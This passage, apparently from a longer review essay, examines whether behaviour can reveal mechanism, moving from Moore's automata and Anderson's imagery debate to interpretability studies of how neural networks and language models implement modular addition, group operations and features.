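3. Repeat the second step, looking one symbol further ahead each time. If a round splits nothing, no later round will.

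The states start in two groups and end in at most twelve, so there can be at most ten rounds of splitting. Any two states that ever behave differently must therefore do so within ten symbols. An experimenter who can restart the box and watch its light throughout needs to run only the 1,024 sequences of ten symbols. If the box matches the parity checker on all of them, it will always match it.

By the same reasoning, two machines with a and b states will always agree if they agree on every sequence of up to a + b − 2 symbols. The stuck counter shows that no lower limit works in general, because it has 10 states, the parity checker has 2, and they first disagree at the tenth symbol. For two machines with n states each, Moore gave the length as 2n − 1 because he also counted the reading taken before any symbol has had an effect.

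The guarantee has little practical use for large systems. A device with only 40 bits of memory can have about a trillion states, and comparing two such devices could require sequences more than two trillion symbols long.

Even a complete set of tests would establish only how the box behaves. A third machine counts 1s in a cycle of four, from 0 to 3 and back to 0, and its light is on at 1 and 3. It has twice as many states as the parity checker, but both respond identically to every input sequence. Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, there is exactly one smallest machine with the same behaviour, ignoring the names of the states. An experimenter could choose that machine as the simplest explanation, but this choice would be an inductive bias, and the box might still contain the four-state counter. Neither evolution nor gradient descent reliably produces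 the smallest mechanism for a job.

A system that the experimenter can't restart is even harder to study. Moore described a four-state machine in which, for any two possible starting states, some test can tell them apart, but no single test can always identify the starting state. The first input symbol, whichever it is, sends two of the states to the same next state, so the experimenter can no longer tell which of the two the machine started in. People present a similar problem because answering one question may affect how they answer the next. A language model with fixed weights is easier to study because a researcher can give it different questions from the same starting point.

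### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about how the mind stores mental images. Some held that it stores them in a picture-like form, while others held that it stores abstract statements about what they show. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle this. A theory of representation predicts almost nothing without an account of the processes that use the representation, and changing those processes can compensate for changing the representation.

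Anderson divided a theory's processes into three kinds. An encoding process E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a process T transforms one representation into another, and a decoding process D turns a representation into a response. Suppose a rule f translates each of the theory's representations into a rival format without ever giving two of them the same translation. We can then write f⁻¹ for the reverse translation and define the rival theory's processes as:

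E*(S) = f(E(S))

T*(I) = f(T(f⁻¹(I)))

D*(I) = D(f⁻¹(I))

In effect, the mechanism in the rival theory converts its representation to the original format, applies the original theory's process, and converts the result back, so it always produces the same response as the original. For example, suppose one device stores 95 in decimal and adds 1 to get 96. A second device stores 95 in binary as 1011111. It could convert this to decimal, add 1, and store the result in binary as 1100000.

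The rival also goes through the original's steps one by one, so it can match the original's response times if it translates and calculates quickly enough. Anderson admitted that he was assuming this speed. He thought knowledge of the brain might rule out that speed, but nobody had that knowledge.

The rival format must also preserve every distinction the original makes. If it recorded the lines of a letter but not which side each was on, the letter and its mirror image would be recorded identically, and no later process could tell them apart.

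Anderson's main example was an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or reversed. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In Anderson's picture theory, the mind represents an R as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored R. In his statement theory, the mind represents the letter as a list of its lines, with their lengths and the angles of their end points. It changes those angles a little at a time and then compares the list with a stored one. Both theories predict that people take longer when the letter is tilted further.

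This example is more convincing than the general proof, because the statement theory doesn't need to translate its list back into a picture at each step. The theory does assume that the angles change gradually, although a single subtraction would give the same result. Anderson replied that this is no more arbitrary than assuming that a picture turns gradually. That seems fair, since a computer can also turn a grid by any angle in one operation.

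Anderson's argument shows how Duhem's problem applies to the mind. An experiment tests a representation together with a process, so a successful prediction supports the pair, not the representation alone. He didn't conclude that psychologists should give up. A theory with indistinguishable rivals can still be wrong, and evidence against it counts against all of them. No theory in 1978 came close to explaining all the results on imagery, so he thought it more useful to build one that did than to argue about pictures and statements.

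### The replies to Anderson

Critics denied that the proof established as much as Anderson claimed. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. This is a good objection for theories that people actually hold. Suppose that in one theory images blur as they fade from memory, and in another statements disappear one at a time. A half-blurred picture doesn't correspond to any particular set of remaining statements. Anderson's proof guarantees that some statement theory matches the picture theory, but perhaps not one that anybody had proposed.

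Hayes-Roth also rejected the idea that a theory that can be adapted to fit a result deserves as much credit as the rival that predicted it. Anderson had tried to answer this objection in advance. He argued that psychologists often only feel that a result follows from a representation, and that when it does follow, it also depends on assumptions about the process. That is a reason to credit the whole theory rather than just the representation, but the theory that predicted the result still deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards.

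Zenon Pylyshyn, who opposed the picture theory, believed that evidence could distinguish between such theories. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he considered "relative complexity evidence" the main kind available. This evidence, which often comes from response times, is about how much more work a system does for some inputs than for others. For example, a device that adds by counting up from the first number needs 58 steps for 41 + 58 but only 12 for 41 + 12, whereas the column adder works through two columns in both cases. If people took equally long over both sums, a defender of counting would have to assume that they count almost five times as fast when the second number is 58. Anderson's proof allows this assumption, but the only reason to make it is to save the theory.

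Patterns of errors can help in the same way. The estimating adder could match the column adder's errors only if its estimates happened to be wrong on exactly the sums that require carrying.

Limits on resources rule out some mechanisms. A device could add any two ten-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table, but the table would need about 81 billion billion entries. A human brain has perhaps a few hundred trillion connections, so people who can add ten-digit numbers must use another method.

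These comparisons assume that we know what counts as one step. A computer with a built-in multiplication instruction multiplies in one step, while one without it may have to add repeatedly. Pylyshyn therefore argued that strong equivalence, or sameness of algorithm, makes sense only relative to a fixed set of basic operations. He proposed that a basic operation should not change with what a person believes or wants.

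Pylyshyn applied this test to an experiment in which people imagined a map and moved their attention between places on it. They took more time to cover longer distances, as they would if they were scanning an inner picture. But he reported that distance made no difference when people imagined a light going off in one place and another coming on elsewhere. This suggests that scanning an image at a steady speed isn't a basic operation of the mind. In the map task, people may have been reproducing what they know about looking at real maps.

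Anderson's proof therefore holds for theories that can use any process at any speed, but his critics are right that evidence can separate theories once their steps and the time each step takes are fixed. The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because Anderson himself thought that simplicity and efficiency might help us tell whether the mind uses one format or several, though probably not what the formats are.

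These considerations can conflict. A single format for pictures and words gives a simpler theory, but Anderson thought three formats would be more efficient. He pointed out that the designers of the programming language INTERLISP had added arrays and strings because lists, its original format, could hold the same information but were slow for some tasks. Lynn Cooper's experiments also suggested that people match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones but take longer to match complicated verbal material. A single-format theory could explain this only if the mind processed words more slowly than it was able to, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient".

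Response times are less useful for studying language models. A standard model does about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so the time per token reveals little about its internal steps. Its errors are still informative, as GPT-4's mistakes in counting letters were.

### One at a time or all at once?

Response times had already proved hard to interpret in a different debate. In 1966 Saul Sternberg gave people a short list of digits to remember, then asked whether a test digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time.

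In the early 1970s James Townsend showed that a system that makes all the comparisons at once can produce exactly the same times. Suppose each comparison takes a random amount of time, and an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has already taken. A serial system, which makes one comparison at a time, needs 40 milliseconds on average for each digit, or 120 for three.

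A parallel device works on all three digits at once and divides the same total capacity equally between the unfinished comparisons. Each starts at a third of full speed and would take 120 milliseconds on average at that speed. Because three are running, the first finishes after only 40 milliseconds on average. The other two then run at half speed, and one of them finishes after another 40. The last runs at full speed and takes 40 more. The total is again 120 on average, and the spread of times is also identical.

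Anderson cited Townsend's work on serial and parallel processing as another example of a question that might have no answer. Townsend later argued the opposite in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), whose subtitle compares the two kinds of model to Tweedledum and Tweedledee but adds that "they can (and should) be distinguished".

Townsend and Nozawa developed one method in 1995, which varies the difficulty of two items independently. Suppose an easy item takes 60 milliseconds and a hard one takes 100, with no random variation, and the person must finish both before responding. The table gives the total time in milliseconds.

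| | One at a time | At once, independently | At once, sharing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| One easy, one hard | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| Both hard | 200 | 100 | 200 |

In the serial system, making an item harder always adds 40 milliseconds, but in the independent parallel system, a second hard item adds nothing because the person is already waiting for the first. Experimenters can look for this difference without knowing the speed of either process.

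The capacity-sharing system still has exactly the same times as the serial one. The test assumes that making one item harder doesn't affect the time spent on the other, but when capacity is shared, it does. A task in which people may respond as soon as they finish either item can help. With two hard items, the serial system could respond after 100 milliseconds, but the sharing system would finish both at 200. This works only if the times are fairly regular, because with the random times in Townsend's original example, both systems would take 100 milliseconds on average to finish the first of two equally hard items.

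Researchers have made progress on this question by changing the task so that different models predict different results. Collecting more response times from Sternberg's original task would have given more precise averages, but the two models would have fitted them equally well.

### Can very different brains do the same thing?

Philosophers use a related idea, multiple realisability, which means that one mental process can occur in physically different systems. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all feel hunger or pain, although their brains are probably too different to share one type of brain state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Many philosophers concluded that, just as a computer program isn't a type of chip, a mental state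 such as hunger can't be a type of brain state.

Anderson showed that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that people and AI systems reason alike. This argument is easily confused with multiple realisability, the idea that the same algorithm can run on different hardware, which the comparison between minds and programs suggests. If so, the physical differences between brains and chips are weak evidence that people and AI systems reason differently.

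Critics reply that the usual examples are less alike than philosophers claim. Lawrence Shapiro made this objection in 2000 about the ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual input, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. These ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so they weren't doing quite the same thing. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex, so the mechanism differed less than it first seemed.

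William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers often describe mental states in less detail than brains. Described broadly, a person and a bee both remember where to find food. If we describe them in enough detail to tell their brains apart, their memories differ too, since a person can also say when they last went there and who was with them. Some differences between mechanisms don't matter. Shapiro points out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one work the same way, whereas a corkscrew that pulls the cork with a pair of levers works differently from one that relies on the user's arm.

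If the critics are right, differences in mechanism tend to appear in behaviour once the tests are detailed enough. Close agreement across many such tests would then be better evidence of a shared mechanism than Anderson's argument implies. It still wouldn't be proof, since the parity checker and the four-state counter work differently but give the same output for every input.

Another dispute is whether psychologists can ignore how a mind is built. Some philosophers have argued that they can, because different hardware can run the same mental processes. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject this inference. They use the example of chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. A player who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching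 could learn a lot from the fact that all the pieces in the front row look alike, because this suggests that they move in the same way. That clue is still useful on a wooden board, even if it might be missing with coconuts.

McGrath and Russin apply this to a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn, who said that a neural network that reasoned like a person would at best be another way of running the symbolic rules psychologists already believed in, and so would teach them little about thought. McGrath and Russin accept that language models may implement grammatical rules. But existing theories don't specify such rules completely, so linguists could still learn from a network's version that the rules work differently from what they had assumed, or that a system can learn them without having them built in.

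### What could more data settle?

More data can rule out some rival mechanisms, but only if they behave differently in a way an observer can test. The parity checker and the stuck counter give different outputs for ten 1s in a row, and the two adders may give different answers for longer sums. Trained networks that behave alike in testing can also behave differently elsewhere. The choice of tests matters more than their number. A thousand short sequences would not expose the stuck counter's fault, but someone who suspected that it might get stuck could check with a single long run of 1s.

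No amount of behavioural data can distinguish the parity checker from the four-state counter, or one of Anderson's theories from a rival constructed to match it exactly. An observer can still choose between them by adding assumptions about which operations are basic or how fast they run, but the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions. Behaviour can also be defined narrowly, as answers alone, or more broadly, to include response times. In Sternberg's data, the answers don't show whether people compare digits one at a time, but the response times rule out at least some of the possibilities.

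The alternative is to look inside. An engineer who opened the box could count its states and so tell the parity checker from the four-state counter. But when a researcher looks inside a neural network, more than one explanation may still fit what they find.

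## Do networks that perform the same task run the same algorithm?

Neural networks are much easier to compare than people, because a researcher can train one design a hundred times on the same data and look inside every copy. If learning from the same experience tends to produce the same method, researchers should be able to see this in networks.

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as a curved edge in a picture, and a circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *Zoom In* (2020), after finding units that respond to curves in several image-recognition networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, distinguishes a weak version,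 in which networks share algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their representations also converge. The weak version could be true even if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is false.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks have come to behave more alike as developers have settled on the same best practices. This is weaker support for universality than it may seem, because building and training networks in the same way could be enough to make them alike.

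### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". All the copies started from the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

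On new sentences of the same kind, each copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, although some of those examples had doubtful labels.

The team then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic test that targets shortcuts. For example, a model might learn to assume that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. This works for many training examples, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. HANS has 1,000 examples of this type, so chance could explain only a few percentage points of difference between copies.

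However, when the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", every copy scored 4% or less on rejecting the false conclusion that the senators helped the managers. So they all relied on the shortcut for passives, but they varied widely in how much they relied on it when the subject and object were swapped.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many weight settings fit the training data equally well, and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one of them. They contrast this with children, who hear different sentences but arrive at similar grammars. If they are right, learners can succeed at the same task by many different methods unless their bias or the data narrows the choice.

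Later work supports the idea that the copies had learned different methods. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues. In a landscape of possible weights where height represents error, the copies that did well on the overlap sentences lay in a separate valley from those that did badly. The better copies used grammar, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

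Small differences in test scores between copies can be misleading, however. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes an experiment with 1,000 copies each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a different task. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of its underlying accuracy was only 0.21. Most of the variation came from the particular sentences in the test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation reflected differences in underlying accuracy.

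### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data.

One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, the growth rate is roughly the number of people each patient infects per day minus the share of patients who recover per day. If each patient infects 0.5 people a day and is ill for 4 days, the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, or 25% a day. If each patient infects 0.35 people a day and is ill for 10 days, the growth rate is 0.35 − 0.1, which is also 0.25. The second epidemic will become much larger because each patient infects 3.5 people in total instead of 2, but early data can't show which epidemic is under way.

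D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in systems for recognising images, processing language and predicting illness. For instance, copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease were about equally accurate on familiar images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

Underspecification means that the training data leave open which algorithm a network will learn. Once the network is trained, an observer's evidence may still leave open which algorithm it learned, and this is called underdetermination. For example, someone who ran only the standard test on one of the BERT copies couldn't tell whether it relied on grammar or on shared words.

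### Addition on a clock face

McCoy and colleagues inferred the copies' methods from their mistakes, but for some small arithmetic tasks, researchers have worked out the method from a network's weights and activity. The best-studied of these is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 3 = 2, because a meeting that starts at 11 and lasts 3 hours ends at 2. Researchers usually use a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 59. They train the network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. Some networks memorise the training sums first and get the others right only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking.

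Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small Transformer does this. Their account later became known as the clock algorithm:

1. **Place the numbers on a circle.** On a 12-hour clock, 11 is at 330° and 3 is at 90°.
2. **Add the angles.** The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. **Read off the answer.** The number at 60° is 2.

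The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it adds two angles A and B by multiplication:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 11 + 3, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from 60°. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but the answers 1 and 3 both score 0.87, so a small error could lead to the wrong answer.

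Networks get a wider margin by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Suppose a second circle has the order 12, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. On this circle, 1 and 3 are each 150° from 2 and score −0.87. The correct answer's scores from the two circles add up to 2. The next-highest total is 1, for 4 and 12, while 1 and 3 each total 0. Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight such circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

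### The pizza algorithm

A Transformer can do the clock algorithm's multiplication with attention, which controls how much information passes between tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with fixed attention and found what they took to be a different algorithm.

This algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 11 and 3 lies halfway from the centre towards 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1, for example, and the midpoint of 6 and 8 lies towards 7. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Finding the right slice requires absolute values, which a network's ordinary units can compute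 easily, rather than multiplication.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 9 and 3 and of 10 and 4 are both at the centre, although the answers are 12 and 2. The formulas for scoring a possible answer c show the same weakness, with w for the angle between neighbouring numbers:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

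The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are the same and 0 when they are opposite. For 11 and 3 it is 0.5.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. On a 59-hour clock, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores when the team tested one circle at a time, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy was 91% with three circles but fell to 33% with only one, and its mistakes with one circle depended on how far apart the numbers were. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its scores depended much less on the distance between the numbers.

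The two complete networks gave the same answers but seemed to reach them differently, like the column adder and the estimating adder. When the team gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, though some may have combined the two. But only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 12% or less of deeper networks, arranged numbers in circles closely enough to meet the team's standard. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future work.

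### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. The sum 11 + 3 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer on the clock must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

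A 59-hour clock doesn't allow this, because 59 is prime. In McCracken and colleagues' account, the network uses approximate lists instead. Each unit responds when the answer falls in a certain stretch of one circle. All the circles support the correct answer, but usually only some support a wrong one, because the circles put the numbers in different orders. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours.

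The team trained several kinds of network with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to most units was close to the sum of two waves, one depending on each number. Replacing units with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although deeper layers of Transformers also needed waves that depended on the total. On a 66-hour clock, where exact lists are possible, the networks tended to use circles that produced them. This is the best evidence that the networks' method resembles the theorem.

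But the abstract algorithm leaves out most of how the network combines the two numbers, which is where Zhong and colleagues found the difference. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of links, which programmers call the same algorithm whichever data structure they use. The clock and the pizza are the same when described this way, but Zhong and colleagues can still be right about the steps.

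Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the claim that these networks follow different steps in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues published and found that it arranged pairs of numbers in a disc, as the pizza algorithm does, rather than around the edge of a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks followed the same pattern, with almost no difference between fixed and ordinary attention. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally.

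Their theorem assumes that each unit adds a wave for one number to a wave for the other, which already excludes the multiplication the clock needs. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurements. These are good for the first layer, but they don't by themselves explain why the two networks' output scores depended so differently on the distance between the numbers. The networks may start the same way and diverge later, or they may differ only in degree.

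A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same kind of solution, because a disc is a flattened doughnut. That is reasonable mathematically, but it again treats networks as the same by describing them less precisely.

### The same algorithm in different circuits

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used many learning rules to train networks to do sums on a 31-hour clock. With some rules, the networks only memorised the training sums, but every rule that led to late generalisation produced the same wave-based method. These rules included deep feedback control, which replaces backpropagation's error signal with feedback that steers the output towards the target. This is direct evidence that different learning rules can produce the same algorithm.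 Networks with the same algorithm can still differ in how many units carry it out.

The circuits still differed. With ordinary backpropagation, the work was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of the first layer's 256 units. This rose to 254 when the team gave every unit a learning signal of equal strength. The addition test didn't reveal two other differences. Networks with spread-out circuits worked better after the team deleted units at random, while those with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had done almost nothing before.

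*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes similar variation in 30 networks that did the parity checker's task perfectly. The experimenters replaced the activity of some units with activity from a different input and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The smallest group that passed this test at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

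Networks that behave differently can also have learned similar algorithms. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained with so many wrong answers that their accuracy was only 0.40%. Their weights still contained much of the usual wave pattern. When researchers extracted the positions of the waves and built an idealised network from them, it got 95.8% of the sums right. Idealising the waves supplied part of the solution, so the original networks had learned something close to the algorithm but not all of it.

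The table shows how the answer for modular addition depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Do successful networks match? |
|---|---|
| Answers to every sum | Yes |
| General approach: overlapping support from several circles | Usually, though some networks remain unexplained |
| Way of combining the two numbers | Disputed |
| Choice of circles | Varies between training runs |
| Number of units doing the work | Varies with the learning rule |

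*What, Where, and How* (2026), which studies models that process computer code, criticises researchers for treating universality, the idea that different networks learn the same algorithm, as a single yes-or-no question. The same criticism applies to claims that people and AI systems use one algorithm, because any two systems that add numbers will match at some level of description.

### Shuffling cards

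The method of adding angles suggested a broader algorithm for combining operations. Suppose a network receives two ways of shuffling five cards and must work out the result of doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form what mathematicians call a permutation group.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a table of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one shuffle after the other. Their networks seemed to share this algorithm, but which matrices they used, and the order in which they learned them, varied between runs. This supported the weak version of universality and counted against the strong one.

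In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2024) found a different algorithm in networks trained on the same kind of task. Suppose the first shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the second moves the third card to the bottom. Together they move the top card to the bottom. According to Stander and colleagues, the networks' units detect facts of this kind, and enough such facts identify the result. Each fact is true of a particular set of shuffles, called a coset. For instance, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the top card to third place.

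The two accounts are hard to separate because a shuffle can be written as a five-by-five matrix of 0s and 1s that shows where each card goes. One entry, for example, is 1 if the top card moves to third place and 0 if it doesn't. A unit that detects this move also looks like one that reads a matrix entry, so some evidence for matrices would fit cosets equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. They tested their explanation by trying to prove from it how accurate a network was, without checking every pair of shuffles. For 45% of their networks on the five-card task, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95%. The two earlier accounts had fitted many measurements, but neither described the networks fully enough to give a useful guarantee.

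McCracken and colleagues count the coset result as evidence for universality across tasks, because their approximate lists are a looser version of cosets. They concede that they haven't tested the many groups whose structure lies between clock arithmetic and shuffling.

### How language models add

Language models learn to add while learning to predict all kinds of text, so their methods may be less tidy. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100, and found that the models arrange numbers along a helix. The helix combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 36 and 46 have the same position on the circle that repeats every 10, because they end in the same digit.

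Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use a version of the clock algorithm to turn the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. They tested this by replacing the models' internal states with the states that a fitted helix predicted, and much of the models' preference for the correct answer survived. They did not fully establish how the layers combine the two helices.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics" instead. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They swapped activity between prompts to find the neurons that mattered most. Many of these responded to simple patterns, such as an answer in a certain range or with a certain remainder. For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost all answers in the 90s and another all answers ending in 5, so both would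 boost 95, much as in the estimating adder based on Claude. Switching off neurons whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models alone can't explain why their two accounts differ. The accounts are also more compatible than their titles suggest, because a neuron whose response rises and falls every 10 numbers and peaks at sums ending in 5 can be described either as a wave or as a rule about last digits.

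The remaining disagreement is about whether the rules form a system. If they come from a helix, the neurons' patterns should repeat at the same few intervals and cover all numbers about equally well. If the model learned the rules one at a time, some numbers should have fewer useful rules, and the model should make more errors on them. Researchers could replace every important neuron's response with a fitted wave, as McCracken and colleagues did in small networks, and check whether the model still made the same mistakes. Preserving only the correct answers would be weaker evidence, because both accounts predict those.

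### Do the same features reappear?

Researchers understand few parts of a language model as well as they understand modular addition, so they often compare features instead of whole algorithms. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction in that state, and some correspond to things people recognise, such as a word, a grammatical role or a topic.

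Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data from the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model really uses.

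The language model was the same each time, so these explanations disagree about a single network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this disagreement by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45° of each other. This is stricter than it sounds, because random directions in such a large space are almost always close to perpendicular.

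On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, while 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. With ten times as much training, the share of these unstable features levelled off at about 8%. A different kind of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's activity less accurately. These results aren't directly comparable with the 30% from Llama, because the lists were shorter and the model was smaller.

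Removing the unstable features made little difference to GPT-2's predictions. It did much less harm than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or rare word fragments.

The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the internal space. As a rough comparison, printers mix cyan, magenta and yellow while screens mix red, green and blue, but both can produce many of the same colours. In a simulation where the team knew the true features, autoencoders likewise found the right region without finding the individual directions. This explains much of the instability in principle, though it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

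The team also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although automatically written descriptions of the features could still look convincing. Usama and Chang had earlier found that untrained networks can seem more alike than trained ones. Here the untrained network had few of the stable features, which is better evidence that they come from something GPT-2 learned.

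Finding a stable list of features in one model doesn't establish that another model has the same features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. *Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2025) compared features instead of neurons and found that most features in a Transformer had a similar one in Mamba, a different design that keeps a running summary of the text. Choosing the best match from thousands of features makes any two models look somewhat alike, but the contrast with the neuron result is still informative. Individual neurons can be a poor unit for comparison if each model spreads the same feature over different neurons.

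*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studies a two-layer Transformer and a small language model, Pythia-70m. It suggests that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features, but with their internal spaces rotated relative to one another. If so, researchers who compare feature directions without first rotating one space to align with the other will underestimate how much the networks share.

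### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that networks can perform well while organising their knowledge badly. They call a representation fractured if the network handles the same thing in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. They propose that gradient descent tends to produce both faults.

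Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the position of a point and outputs its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked from randomly altered versions. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks of the same structure to draw the same pictures.

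The networks produced almost identical pictures but responded differently to changes in their weights. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth, while changes to the trained version tended to distort the picture without altering any recognisable part. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence more generally, since representations can match in everything an observer normally sees and still differ when someone intervenes on them.

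These networks clearly produce the same output with different internal organisation, but they are limited evidence about language models. Each network drew only one picture, and representing the mouth as a movable part doesn't help a network draw a single skull. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls, some with open mouths, might learn to represent it that way. The bred networks also had a different history, because people had selected many earlier pictures on the way to the skull. And gradient descent can produce orderly structure too, such as the circles in networks that learned modular addition, where the same structure helps with every sum.

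## Do people and language models generalise alike from the same examples?

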